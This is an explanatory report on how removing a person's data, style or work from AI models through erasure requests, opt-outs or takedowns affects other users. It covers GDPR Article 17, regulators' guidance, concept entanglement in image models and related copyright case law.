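# When removing one person's data or work from an AI model harms other people's lawful uses

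## How one removal request affects everyone who uses a model

A removal request is a demand that an AI model stop holding or producing a person's data, a work, a name, a face or a voice. Private individuals, artists, publishers and film studios send such requests to the companies behind chatbots and image generators. Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has let people demand that organisations delete their personal data. Engineers have looked for ways to do the same inside a trained model through machine unlearning, which means changing the model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain material, without training it again from the start.

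A model mixes what it learns from one person's material with what it learns from everyone else's. What it has learned about one watercolourist, for example, overlaps with what it has learned about watercolour. A change made for one requester can therefore affect people who made no request, such as another painter in the same genre, a man with the same surname, or a woman with a similar face.

### How training mixes everything together

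An image generator or chatbot is a very large formula. It contains numbers called weights, often billions of them, which are set during training and determine the output for any given prompt. To train a model, a developer gathers material, such as captioned pictures from the web, cleans and labels it, and feeds it through the model in small batches. After each batch, the training program measures the error in the model's output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this a huge number of times. When training ends, the developer keeps the weights, and the model can run without the pictures. It uses the same weights for every prompt from every user.

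During training, one photograph of a horse changes a vast number of a model's weights by tiny amounts, and thousands of other photographs of horses, donkeys, fields and fences change the same weights. The French data protection authority's guidance, *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (CNIL, 2026), describes each item's contribution as "diffuse" and treats methods for tracing it as unfinished research.

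Some items leave a clearer mark because the model memorises them. Its weights store the material in a form that lets the model reproduce it recognisably, sometimes word for word. *Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) points out that even memorised material is only implicit in the weights, not stored as a separate record. The paper also warns against inferring a model's contents from its training data, since a record used in training may leave nothing retrievable, and a model may produce statements about a person that no record contained.

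Each row in a database has an address, so an administrator can delete one row without changing the others. Kolpakov's *The AI right to unlearn* points out that an AI, by contrast, cannot simply "delete row 42".

A search index is closer to a database than to a model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2019 ruling in which the Court of Justice of the European Union expected Google to suppress certain links when someone in the EU searched for a person's name, but not necessarily to delete anything from the underlying storage. This remedy is workable because an index consists of separate entries, so a link can be removed from the results for one name and stay available under other searches. An image generator's weights contain no separate entries that could be delisted in this way.

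However, a few simpler kinds of model store some training examples explicitly, and many chatbots search an attached document store before they answer. CNIL notes that in such cases a provider can find the person's data and act on it.

### Three kinds of request, four parties

Erasure is the deletion of personal data under Article 17 of the GDPR, which requires an organisation to erase data "without undue delay" when one of several grounds applies, such as no longer needing the data for the purpose it collected them for. Britain's retained version, the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), begins Article 17 with the same duty. In an example from CNIL, a developer trains a model for insurers on real cases, and a claimant discovers that certain questions make the model reveal the details of his financial settlement. He asks the developer to erase those details.

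An opt-out is a rightsholder's declaration that a work may not be used to train models. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets people copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved that use. An illustrator who puts a machine-readable reservation on her portfolio site has opted out. She can do this without having seen a single offending picture, and her reservation is addressed to whoever collects data next.

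A takedown is a demand to stop showing or offering specific unlawful content. For example, a film studio might find that an image service returns pictures of its cartoon mouse and tell the service to stop. The studio may not care what is in the model's weights, as long as the service no longer returns pictures of the mouse.

Every removal request involves a requester and a provider, the company that trains the model or offers it to users. Often a court or regulator has to decide what the provider must do. A bystander is anyone else whose lawful use of the model gets worse because of the removal. Bystanders may never learn of a removal, and those who do usually find out when a prompt that used to work stops working.

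In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, after ChatGPT produced a false account of a Norwegian man, Hjalmar Holmen, murdering two of his children. The group wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further, to remove the falsehood. OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT to which it had since added online search. The case is still pending, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission now has the file, according to Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026). The complaint rests on the GDPR's accuracy rule rather than on Article 17, but the remedy would have the same reach as an erasure from the model's weights, because fine-tuning changes numbers that also produce the answers about everybody else, including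 other people called Holmen.

The "provider" of a model is often a chain of companies. Graßhoff and colleagues trace personal data from the dataset's supplier through the model's developer and distributor to the host that runs it for users. They report that actors in such chains usually know only those one step away. When the developer publishes the weights for download, no one can see where the chain ends. Users have downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times, and correcting a model at Meta does not change those copies.

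Regulators handle much of this case by case. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took that approach in a 2024 opinion on whether a model counts as anonymous and so falls outside the GDPR. For a model to qualify, it must be very unlikely that anyone could identify the people behind the training data or extract their data through queries. When a model doesn't meet that standard, France's CNIL judges whether a response to a request is proportionate by weighing the sensitivity of the data and the risk to the requester against the burden on the provider, without considering the loss to other users.

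### Removing the horse and losing the donkey

In the clearest demonstration of that loss, *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) used a range of existing methods to remove the concept "horse" from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image model. A concept here is anything a model has learned to produce when prompted, whether an object, an artist's style or a person.

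Researchers then tried three kinds of prompt on each model altered to remove the concept "horse". The first named the horse, the second described a jockey at a racetrack without using the word, and the third asked for a donkey. With ESD, a relatively mild removal method, the model produced no horse for the first prompt and a good donkey for the third, but it still showed the jockey on a horse. This is leakage, in which a removed concept reappears under prompts that do not name it. STEREO, a more aggressive method, largely prevented leakage but also ruined the model's images of donkeys.

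Suppose a developer removes the concept of a horse from a model. A donkey is a neighbour of the horse, meaning a concept that overlaps with the removed one but that nobody asked to remove. Spillover is the damage the removal does to neighbours and to the people who lawfully use them. Those people are bystanders, such as someone illustrating a children's book about a donkey.

The cause is entanglement, which means that the model's internal representations of two concepts overlap, so changing one changes the other. The model computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, as it turns a prompt into a picture. Each list can be treated as a point in space, and the points for prompts that produce horses form a cloud. The donkey cloud overlaps the horse cloud because the two animals share a body plan and much of their scenery, while the castle cloud is far away. An edit strong enough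 to shift the whole horse cloud also shifts the donkey points inside it.

Wang and colleagues measure the overlap as the share of horse points that have a neighbour's point within the typical distance between two horse points. The result runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1.

| Concept | Estimated overlap with its neighbours | Some of the neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.89 | puppy, labrador |
| horse | 0.81 | donkey, foal, mare |
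| castle | 0.27 | fortress, palace, citadel |

The number of neighbours matters less than one might guess. Horse has seven and castle six, but "mare" alone accounts for 0.78 of horse's 0.81. The absolute values should be treated with some caution because they vary with where and when in the computation they are measured. At an earlier step, for example, castle scores 0.77. The ranking of concepts is more stable, and it predicts which removals will cause damage. Wang and colleagues use the ranking to derive the minimum damage that any removal method must cause if the removal is also to withstand indirect prompts.

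*Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) describes how removal methods that work from reference pictures can also suppress unrelated things that share a shape or pose with the target. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) adds that confining an edit to the part of the picture where the target appears does not by itself protect closely related categories. A provider who removes horses from a model and then checks only that it still draws castles can easily miss these effects. For that reason, *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) treats preserving related concepts and preserving unrelated ones as separate goals.

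Wang and colleagues tested only objects, such as horses, and list artistic styles and identities as open questions. The same mechanism should apply wherever representations overlap. Bogen and colleagues raise a similar concern from copyright law, that to stop a model from drawing a cartoon too close to Mickey Mouse, a provider might have to make it unlearn other cartoon mice that infringe nothing. A provider has to measure the size of the effect for each painter or face.

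### Deleting the record, removing what the model learned, hiding the result

"Take me out of the model" can mean at least three different operations, and they have different effects on bystanders.

A provider can delete the photograph from the training data, and the next model will train without it. The existing weights don't change, so the deletion neither affects current users nor helps the requester with the current model. For this reason, CNIL recommends that providers tell requesters whether they have read a request as being about the dataset or the model. Deciding what to delete also takes judgement. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a person's request to delete all pictures of her includes family photographs or a stranger's snapshot with her in the background.

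Removing what the model learned from the record is much harder. The surest way is to train a new model from scratch on the reduced dataset, which is often prohibitively expensive. The EDPB (2026) accepts in draft guidelines on web scraping that present techniques cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. Even retraining does not guarantee that the unwanted output disappears. Bogen and colleagues cite CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures under Creative Commons licences. The dataset held no unlicensed copies of Disney's drawings, but people's own holiday photographs from Disney World were enough for the model to produce a recognisable Mickey Mouse.

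The remaining operation is to stop the model from showing the material. An output filter, a check outside the weights, can block or change what the model was about to return, but it leaves the material in place. This is the central dispute in the Norwegian case. By noyb's account in Irish Legal News' *GDPR complaint after ChatGPT accuses man of murdering children*, OpenAI had earlier said that it could not erase false information but could "block" it on certain prompts. noyb's lawyer replied that hiding falsehoods from users while still processing them is not enough. A filter can also require the provider to keep what the requester wants removed, since software that screens out Spiderman has to recognise Spiderman. Filters also affect people who made no request, such as those who shared a name on ChatGPT's block list.

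Editing a model's weights, like filtering its outputs, can hide material without removing it. Bogen and colleagues class most unlearning methods for generative models as suppression, even those that edit the weights, because they make an output less likely without guaranteeing that the underlying material is gone. The jockey's horse is one example. A provider that has run an unlearning method can truthfully report that it changed the weights, even though the requester's data or work may still be in the model. For sensitive data, such as health data or political opinions, the EDPB's draft proposes strengthening filters immediately when something slips through, and using unlearning in the longer term if the technique becomes good enough.

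### What a request sets in motion

The provider first has to work out what the requester is entitled to. Claims about personal data and copyrighted drawings come under different laws, and either may require less than the requester asked for, or something else. The provider then has to choose whether to change the training data, the weights, a document store that the model retrieves from, or the output. If it edits the weights, it also has to pick a method. A stronger method will probably make the model reveal less of the removed material but also affect more of its unrelated output.

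After the edit, somebody has to test whether direct or indirect prompts can still elicit the concept, and how the edit has affected related concepts. A court or regulator can then weigh those results against the requester's right. The remaining questions are who pays for the removal and for the damage to bystanders, and how an order should specify what the provider must remove, from where, and how much harm to other people's lawful uses is acceptable.

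## Reading a personal-data request: what erasure law requires of a model

Suppose a woman kept a public blog about her depression fifteen years ago. A developer's crawler copied it, and a chatbot now repeats details of her treatment when someone types her name. She asks the provider to erase her data. If she lives in the EU, the GDPR governs her request. The provider has a month to respond, or up to three if the request is complex and the provider tells her it needs more time.

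Under the GDPR, the provider is a "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. It has to find out whether she has a ground for erasure, whether an exception applies, whether the weights hold her data, and what it can reasonably do if they do. The regulation lists the grounds and exceptions, but how they apply to weights is much less settled, and other users have the most to lose on that question.

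### Grounds for erasure

Article 17(1) contains six grounds, and the blogger needs only one. A provider must erase personal data if:

- it no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for;
- the person withdraws consent and the provider has no other legal basis;
- the person objects under Article 21 and the provider has no overriding legitimate grounds for continuing;
- it processed the data unlawfully;
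- another EU or national law requires erasure;
- it collected the data when offering an online service to a child.

Developers rarely rely on consent for scraped data, because they have no contact with the people whose pages they copy. Most rely instead on "legitimate interest", which lets an organisation use personal data without consent if the use is necessary for its own or a third party's interest and the person's interests don't outweigh that interest. People can object at any time for reasons related to their own situation. The organisation must then stop unless it can demonstrate compelling grounds that override theirs. CNIL treats erasure from a model as largely a consequence of this right to object.

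The blogger might have a stronger case on the unlawfulness ground. Article 9 prohibits the use of data about health, ethnic origin, political opinions and a few other sensitive matters unless a specific exemption applies. If none does, the provider can't justify keeping the data by arguing that its own reasons matter more. But one exemption covers data that a person has "manifestly made public" herself, and this may include what she posted on her blog.

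The choice of ground also affects other users. When a person objects, the provider can give reasons for keeping the data, including its users' interests. If the processing was unlawful from the start, Article 17(1) does not allow that argument, and the provider needs an exception to keep the data.

### The exceptions and the people they protect

Under Article 17(3), the duty to erase falls away to the extent that processing is necessary for certain purposes.

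| Purpose | Could it protect a bystander? |
|---|---|
| Freedom of expression and information | Possibly, with a stretched argument |
| A legal obligation or public task | Only if the law requires the provider to use the data |
| Public health | Only where the processing itself serves public health |
| Archiving in the public interest, research or statistics | Some researchers, if erasure would seriously impair the work |
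| Legal claims | No, except as a party to a dispute |

Degraded quality for other users is not one of the listed exceptions, even if the provider can show that removing the blogger would make its chatbot worse at discussing depression or garble its answers about three other women with her name.

Among the exemptions to erasure, the one for freedom of expression and information comes closest to protecting other users. It includes the freedom to receive information, so it can protect readers as well as speakers. But the provider has to show that processing *the requester's* data is necessary for that freedom. The exemption fits a voter who wants to read about a minister's criminal record. It is harder to apply to a watercolourist whose tool gets worse after another painter's data are erased, because she has no interest in those data. She would have to argue that the provider can't remove them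 without damaging her tool, and that her own expression therefore depends on keeping them. The overlap between concepts in a model gives her argument some basis, but it fails if the provider could have used a less damaging method.

The bystander's interests may count for more in the balancing that follows an objection. Article 21 does not specify whose compelling grounds count, and the legitimate-interest test expressly includes the interests of third parties, so a provider could present evidence of harm to its users. Recital 4 of the GDPR's explanatory preamble also describes data protection as a right that must be balanced against other rights in line with proportionality. But the provider has to choose to raise the harm to users, because the bystander takes no part in the exchange.

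Some bystanders have data rights of their own. Graßhoff and colleagues point out that unlearning can affect some subgroups much more than others, which may conflict with the GDPR's principles of fairness and accuracy. If an edit makes the chatbot attribute the blogger's illness to another woman with the same name, the other woman can complain that the data about her is false. The watercolourist has no similar complaint, because a bad picture of a harbour isn't personal data about her.

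### Do the weights contain personal data?

Article 17 clearly applies to a training dataset that contains the blog. It applies to the model's weights only if they also contain personal data, and European authorities disagree on whether they do.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, that language models don't store personal data. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its weights capture numerical relationships between them. In the authority's view, neither the tokens nor the relationships refer to any individual. The model composes a sentence about a person anew each time from probabilities. The authority concludes that storing a model is not processing personal data, so nobody can demand erasure from it. People can still make demands about the inputs and outputs of the provider's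 system.

The obvious objection to the Hamburg authority's reading is that models can memorise training text. The authority replied that extracting memorised text may take disproportionate effort, and that an output can match a training record by coincidence. On its reading, Article 17 would pose little risk to bystanders, because no requester could use it to force a change to the weights. Requesters could only get control over the output.

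The EDPB took a different position five months later in Opinion 28/2024, which it issued at the Irish regulator's request. In a passage that Graßhoff and colleagues quote, it wrote that personal data may "remain 'absorbed' in the parameters of the model", even when nobody designed the model to reveal it. It therefore calls for a case-by-case test of whether anyone could extract the data. CNIL has since applied this approach and concluded that large language models trained on public sources generally contain personal data, because they can provide information about people, especially public figures.

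The EDPB's view matters more in practice because the board's role is to keep national authorities consistent, though only the Court of Justice can settle the question. The EDPB's test also fits the technical evidence better. Hamburg's description of tokens is accurate, but it would apply equally to a model that reproduces the blogger's account of their worst week word for word on request.

### Finding the person and choosing a response

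Even if a model contains personal data, the provider may be unable to find the data about the person making the request. Under Article 11, an organisation that doesn't need to identify people doesn't have to collect extra information just to answer their requests. CNIL accepts that a provider generally can't locate everything a model has memorised about one person. The provider must then, if possible, let her supply more information, such as a username, a photograph, or the prompts that produced her data. CNIL also recommends that developers of generative AI keep a set of test prompts for checking what the model has retained. If the provider can't rule out memorisation, it should tell her so.

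The blogger's evidence may be misleading because the chatbot could have invented the details or found her blog through a live web search. In either case, editing the weights would harm other users without solving her problem.

Graßhoff and colleagues worry that providers could exploit Article 11 by claiming that they can't identify anybody. They also see a reason for restraint, because searching a model for one person's data means attacking it in ways that may expose someone else's. Other people's interests rarely come up in the debate over erasure, and here the concern is their privacy, not their use of the model.

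Once the provider has found her data, lawyers disagree about how much it must do. Juliussen, Rui and Johansen argued in 2023 (cited by Graßhoff and colleagues) that only full retraining is proven to guarantee erasure, so people can demand it under Article 17. CNIL disagrees. In one of its examples, a public figure asks a provider to erase her from a language model that properly informs users about what public figures do. The provider may in principle refuse because retraining would cost a great deal. CNIL gives more weight to requests where the output could do serious harm, for example by attributing a crime to someone or presenting a living person as dead.

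CNIL's approach seems more realistic, since a provider that retrained its model for every request would never finish retraining. CNIL also suggests handling several requests in one periodic retraining and using filters in the meantime. It warns that better unlearning techniques may oblige providers to grant requests they can refuse today.

Damage to the model might also justify refusing an erasure request. Graßhoff and colleagues describe "catastrophic unlearning", in which a model's performance can deteriorate exponentially as a provider removes more data. They consider it unclear how far this would excuse a provider from complying. Providers of high-risk systems have another argument, because Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires those systems to maintain appropriate accuracy.

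These arguments protect bystanders only indirectly, through the provider's freedom to run a business, and the provider may not mind the damage bystanders suffer. An image company, for example, might accept losing a few customers who draw donkeys in order to resolve an erasure request.

Erasure can also create duties further down the supply chain. A provider that runs the model only on its own servers has one copy to update. A provider that has supplied the model to other companies must notify them of the erasure under Article 19, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If a provider has published the model, Article 17(2) requires it to take reasonable steps to inform others who process the data. CNIL would have providers pass on updated versions, if necessary with contracts that forbid use of the old ones. Such updates would also pass on the damage that the erasure did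 to neighbouring concepts.

### What search-engine law contributes

European courts faced a similar conflict over search engines. In 1998 the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed notices of a property auction connected with Mario Costeja González's social security debts. More than a decade later, a Google search for his name still led to them. Spain's data protection authority rejected his complaint against the newspaper, which had published the notices lawfully, but upheld his complaint against Google.

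In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court of Justice held that a search engine may have to remove links from the results for a person's name even when the linked page is lawful. It also held that the public's interest in finding the page that way can prevail if the person plays a role in public life. Anyone who searches for property auctions can still find the newspaper page about Mario Costeja González, who brought the complaint. Someone else with his name would lose only one link from the results for that name, to a page about a different person.

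*GC and Others* (C-136/17, 2019) dealt with sensitive data. Four people had asked Google to remove links to material including a satirical photomontage of a politician and reports of a conviction for sexual assaults on children. The GDPR's restrictions on sensitive data, if applied strictly, would have made it almost impossible to run a search engine, since no operator can check every page before linking to it. The Court held that the restrictions apply only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which in practice means that the operator has to examine a link when somebody asks it to.

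The Court also required search engines to consider whether a link is strictly necessary for internet users' freedom of information. It had in mind users who might want to reach the page by searching for the person's name. It had no reason to consider people making unrelated searches, because removing the link doesn't affect them.

### How the EDPB applies it to models

AI developers have the same difficulty with sensitive data. As Jameson notes in *Mind the gap*, none of the exemptions in Article 9 applies neatly to model development, yet broad scraping is likely to pick up some sensitive data. To deal with this, the EDPB draws on *GC and Others* in a draft that was open for comment until 30 October, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026).

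A developer can rely on the ruling only if its processing has relevant similarities to a search engine's, it collects sensitive data unintentionally, and it can't readily tell beforehand what it will collect. It must also do what lies within its powers to keep the data from spreading. For the EDPB, that includes at least the following:

- **Before collection:** define precise criteria, filter out sensitive data, and exclude sites that structurally contain it.
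- **After collection:** delete sensitive data from the dataset as soon as anyone identifies it, including when a person's request plausibly indicates that it is there.
- **During development:** test the model, make it resistant to attempts to extract data, and add output filters.
- **After release:** monitor the output, and block sensitive data immediately if it appears, for example by restricting certain prompts or functions.

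The EDPB would accept unlearning as an alternative to filters or retraining if it could "guarantee deletion of specific data from a model". If Bogen and colleagues are right to describe most current methods for generative models as suppression, those methods wouldn't qualify. So for now, the blogger would probably get her blog deleted from the dataset and the model's output filtered.

The draft offers less to people whose complaints involve less sensitive data. For ordinary personal data, the EDPB describes measures that can help a developer justify relying on legitimate interest. One is a list on which people can object in advance, by giving details that identify them on particular sites, so that the crawler never collects their data. This option probably harms other users least. Leaving out one person's pages before training should affect them very little, because the model can learn about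 depression or watercolour from many other pages.

The same can't be assumed of restrictions applied after release. A provider that stops its chatbot from discussing mental illness in connection with any named person will protect the blogger but also hinder a student writing about Virginia Woolf. The EDPB asks providers to verify regularly that their measures prevent the collection and spread of sensitive data, but not to assess how much those measures restrict other users.

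### Does the comparison with search engines hold?

Privacy World, a blog of the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, argues that the EDPB has extended the flexibility of search-engine law to AI models, which lack the feature that justified it. The Court could be lenient with search engines, it says, because they can always undo the harm to one person by removing a link, and that person can check that they have. A model's provider can only filter the output, while the data stays in the weights. The blog also argues that if filters count in the provider's favour under the legitimate-interest test, authorities end up weighing the provider's effort instead of the actual effect on people.

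Their criticism is right about the remedy, but less so about what happens before a request arrives. Like a search engine, a developer that crawls billions of pages can't check each one for somebody's medical history. It is reasonable to expect either of them to act once someone points out the problem, but they differ in what they can do next.

| | Removing a search result | Filtering a model's output | Editing the weights |
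|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | One link, in searches for one name | Any answer that the filter catches | Numbers used for every answer |
| Where the information remains | On the original page and under other searches | In the weights | Possibly still in the weights |
| Effect on people with the same name | They lose one link | They may lose every answer about them | They may get worse or false answers |
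| How the requester can check | By searching for her name | By trying prompts | By trying prompts, with no guarantee |

A chatbot has no single link to remove, so a filter has to cover many possible answers. A crude filter checks only for the blogger's name, while a better one has to recognise her story in any wording, including in answers to prompts that never mention her. Even so, a filter is closer to the search-engine remedy than an edit to the weights is, because the provider can narrow it or switch it off for other users.

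Privacy World's objection that filters leave the data in place is serious for the requester. But *Google Spain* also left the data in place, on the newspaper's website. Costeja González got relief from one harm, that anyone who searched his name would find his old debts. A filter that reliably stops the chatbot from revealing the blogger's treatment gives her much of what he got if her complaint is similar, but not if she objects to the company holding her data at all.

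The comparison with search engines can't justify editing a model's weights where the edit affects other people's uses, because the Court never had to consider how removal would affect unrelated searches. A regulator who orders a change to a model's weights has to consider its effect on unrelated uses, which neither judgment addresses.

### What regulators have asked for so far

Regulators' recent work with AI companies has mostly concerned stages before data removal. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Its report *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) reviews five years of its AI supervision, which is voluntary, separate from formal inquiries, and meant to influence products before they process anyone's data. The report has a section on the right to object but none devoted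 to erasure.

The commission can be more forceful. In August 2024 it went to Ireland's High Court over X's use of Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop using posts from that spring and summer. That agreement concerned training data, but noyb's complaint about Hjalmar Holmen, which is also before the commission, asks for a change to a model.

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has taken a similar approach. It chose eleven developers to supervise by looking at how likely each was to break the rules, how much of the British market it held and whether it trained on riskier kinds of data, as Stan reported in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (2026). Ten of them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Stability AI, have made or promised changes. The ICO paused its work with the eleventh, xAI, when it opened a formal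 investigation into Grok.

The ICO expects developers to have a lawful basis for training, explain what they do, enable people to exercise their rights and show that their safeguards reduce risk, according to *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026). The companies' commitments include stronger ways for people to exercise their rights. The specific examples in Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* are more modest, and neither involves a change to model weights. Anthropic updated its privacy policy for people who don't use its products, and Apple promised to add details of its purposes, safety measures and exclusion filters to its documentation.

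The ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models* summarises developers' responses to a consultation. The developers mainly argued that retraining a model to erase someone's influence was impractical or not technically feasible, and they proposed handling erasure in the application, particularly with output filters. The ICO now acknowledges that current training practices make it technically difficult to comply with data protection law, and it has raised the problem with the government.

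A regulator could go much further and order a company to delete whole models, as the US Federal Trade Commission has done. An order to remove one person's data from a working model would seem less drastic, but it would be harder to carry out and verify, and the result would affect everyone who still uses the model.

### Proposed changes in the EU, and California's approach

The European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify digital law. One amendment would have narrowed the definition of personal data, which could have put some datasets and models outside the GDPR. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, strongly opposed it in February 2026, according to Harbottle & Lewis' *Data protection update*. That amendment has been dropped, although attempts to revive it continue,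 according to Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026), a law firm's summary of a paper by the legal scholar Douwe Korff.

Another amendment in the original proposal would require a developer who finds sensitive data in a model to remove the data or, if that took disproportionate effort, to prevent the model from using them in its output or disclosing them. This would write the EDPB's preference for filters into law, at least for sensitive data. Until legislators adopt such a change, Articles 9 and 17 apply to providers as they stand.

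Hamburg and the EDPB disagree on whether a model can contain personal data, but California has settled the question by statute. Since 2025, its Consumer Privacy Act has recognised that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems capable of outputting it. But the right to deletion is narrower than in Europe. It covers only information that a business collected from the consumer herself, and the Act largely excludes information she has made publicly available. A Californian blogger whose public posts were scraped into a model would probably have no right to have them deleted.

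The Californian Act comes closer to mentioning bystanders. A business can refuse deletion where it needs the information to ensure another consumer's right of free speech, and consumers' rights under the Act must not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of other people. A Californian watercolourist could cite these provisions, but she would have to persuade a court that a worse painting tool interferes with her freedom of speech.

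## Reading a copyright claim, an artist's opt-out or a takedown notice

A painter known for loose watercolours of fishing harbours finds that an image generator imitates her style whenever a user types her name, and she asks the provider to remove that style from the model. Copyright almost certainly doesn't entitle her to that, though it may entitle her to something narrower, such as an end to near-copies of one particular painting. If the provider removes her style anyway, which no law requires, the model may get worse at harbour scenes and loose watercolours for other users.

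The provider can avoid some of that damage by working out what the law covers before changing the model. The law treats a style, a single work, an opt-out and a person's face differently.

### Style and expression

Copyright protects the particular way an author expresses an idea, not the idea itself. Nearly every country follows this rule because the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property extends copyright "to expressions and not to ideas". In one of the painter's harbour scenes, the arrangement of boats, the shapes of the washes and the choice of colours are expression. Her habit of painting on wet paper with a low horizon and one red boat is a style, which any other painter may use.

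Style and expression can be hard to separate in a single picture. In 1987 a federal court in New York compared a film poster with Saul Steinberg's *New Yorker* cover of the world as seen from Ninth Avenue. The judge called style "one ingredient" of expression and counted the poster's similar sketchy style against the film studio. But the studio lost because its illustrator had also copied particular buildings, lettering and the street layout. Anyone could still use the idea of a New Yorker's short-sighted view of the world.

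The EU's Court of Justice set out its test for copyright infringement in December 2025, in two joined disputes about furniture, *Mio* and *konektra*. A later object infringes if it recognisably reproduces the creative elements of the earlier one, and a similar overall impression isn't enough. The IPKat's *CJEU broadly follows AG and recognizability approach in Mio/konektra judgment* criticises the Court for not specifying who must recognise those elements. An interior designer will notice borrowings that a layperson misses, and the blog predicts "endless chaos" once courts apply the test to AI output.

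That criticism is fair for borderline pictures, but it is of limited help to the painter, because anyone judging whether her work is recognisable has to compare an output with a particular painting. A provider can therefore ask her which paintings she means and which outputs resemble them. If she sends an output in which her *Harbour at Low Tide* is plainly recognisable, she has a claim about that painting, but copyright gives her no right to have new harbour scenes removed just because they are in her style.

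A memorised work is different. If a user types the title of an artist's painting and gets back a close copy, the model has reproduced her expression, even though the copy came from the model's weights instead of a file. The provider has to deal with that painting, but can do so without affecting what the model can produce in the rest of the genre.

Cartoon characters fall somewhere between a style and a single work. A sufficiently distinctive character can be protected apart from any one drawing, so a studio can object to pictures of the character in new poses. But the Mickey Mouse of the 1928 film *Steamboat Willie* has been in the public domain in the United States since January 2024, and Americans may draw that version as they like. A provider that erased everything called "Mickey Mouse" would also remove that version, many lawful parodies, and perhaps some of the unrelated cartoon mice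 that worried Bogen and colleagues.

Artists sometimes use laws other than copyright to stop imitation. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, the first copyright class action against image-generation companies, the artists also accuse Midjourney of false endorsement because it promoted its service with a list of artists whose styles it could imitate. A judge allowed that claim to proceed in 2024. Because the claim concerns the commercial use of the artists' names, a court could remedy it without changing the model's ability to generate images. The judge has moved the hearing on summary judgment, which could decide the case without a trial, to 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026).

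### What an opt-out reserves

Suppose the painter acts earlier and puts a notice on her website that nobody may use her pictures to train AI. Her notice concerns the copies made to train a model. A crawler downloads each picture, and the developer stores it, resizes it and loads it during training. In the EU, each of those copies needs either permission or an exception to copyright.

Under Article 4(3) of the 2019 copyright directive, the exception for text and data mining applies only if the rightsholder has not "expressly reserved" the use in an appropriate manner, such as by machine-readable means for works online. If the reservation is valid, the ordinary rule applies and the developer needs permission to copy the work. The reservation does not give the painter control over her style or over a stranger's new picture of a harbour. It also does not bind universities and other research organisations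 that mine works for scientific research, because Article 3 gives them a separate exception without an opt-out.

Lawyers have disagreed about whether Article 4 covers the training of generative models at all. Verfassungsblog (2025) described the debate as open and said the Court of Justice would have to decide it. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar has since given an opinion in the Court's first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google*. He proposed that the exception does, as a rule, permit training (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026), but the judges are free to reject his proposal.

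He also accepts opt-outs made through robots.txt, a file in which a website lists what crawlers may and may not collect, Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EuGH-Gutachten*. He accepts Google-Extended too, a signal Google created so that sites could refuse AI training. A sentence in a site's terms of use might suffice if current crawlers can reliably understand it. Developers must in any case have lawful access to what they copy, so they can't use obvious pirate sites or get around technical barriers.

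The legal effect of an opt-out can depend on what software could read when the work was copied. In December 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg rejected a photographer's claim against LAION, a non-profit that compiles datasets of captioned images. A stock-photo site had banned automated use in a notice written in ordinary English, but the photographer couldn't show that software in 2021 could read such a ban and act on it. The same notice might count today, because language models can read terms of use. A provider that receives a complaint about an ignored opt-out therefore needs to know when it copied the work and how the opt-out was worded.

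Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, argues that an opt-out works only if there are clear criteria for a valid reservation of rights, which in practice means a standard machine-readable format. Meta funded the research, and an opt-out suits AI developers much better than having to license every work. But artists also have an interest in clear standards. At present, a painter can set rules for her own site but not for the gallery, newspaper or fan page that has posted the same picture, and it's unclear whether her reservation covers those copies.

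Leaving one painter's pictures out before training does little harm to other users, as with the blogger's pages. If thousands of painters opted out, the next model might well be worse at watercolour, but its users would only be missing material the painters had chosen not to supply.

### Opting out after training

Many artists learn about a model only once it is on sale. If the developer copied the painter's pictures last year and she adds her reservation today, the earlier copying remains lawful as long as it met the exception's other conditions, because nothing in Article 4(3) makes a reservation retroactive. But Article 4(2) allows developers to keep their copies only for as long as text and data mining requires, so she can argue that they should delete the pictures once training is over. If the developer crawls her site again for a new model, her reservation applies to the new copies.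 The law is less clear on reusing the old files for another round of training, but that involves fresh copying, and a cautious developer would leave her pictures out.

The artist's position is stronger if her rights were already reserved when the crawler copied her pictures. The developer then couldn't rely on the exception that the reservation excludes. Unless another exception applied, she can demand that the developer delete the pictures from its dataset, and she may be able to claim damages. Whether the developer must also change the model depends on whether the model itself contains a copy of her work, or whether a court will order changes to a model as a remedy for unlawful copying during its development.

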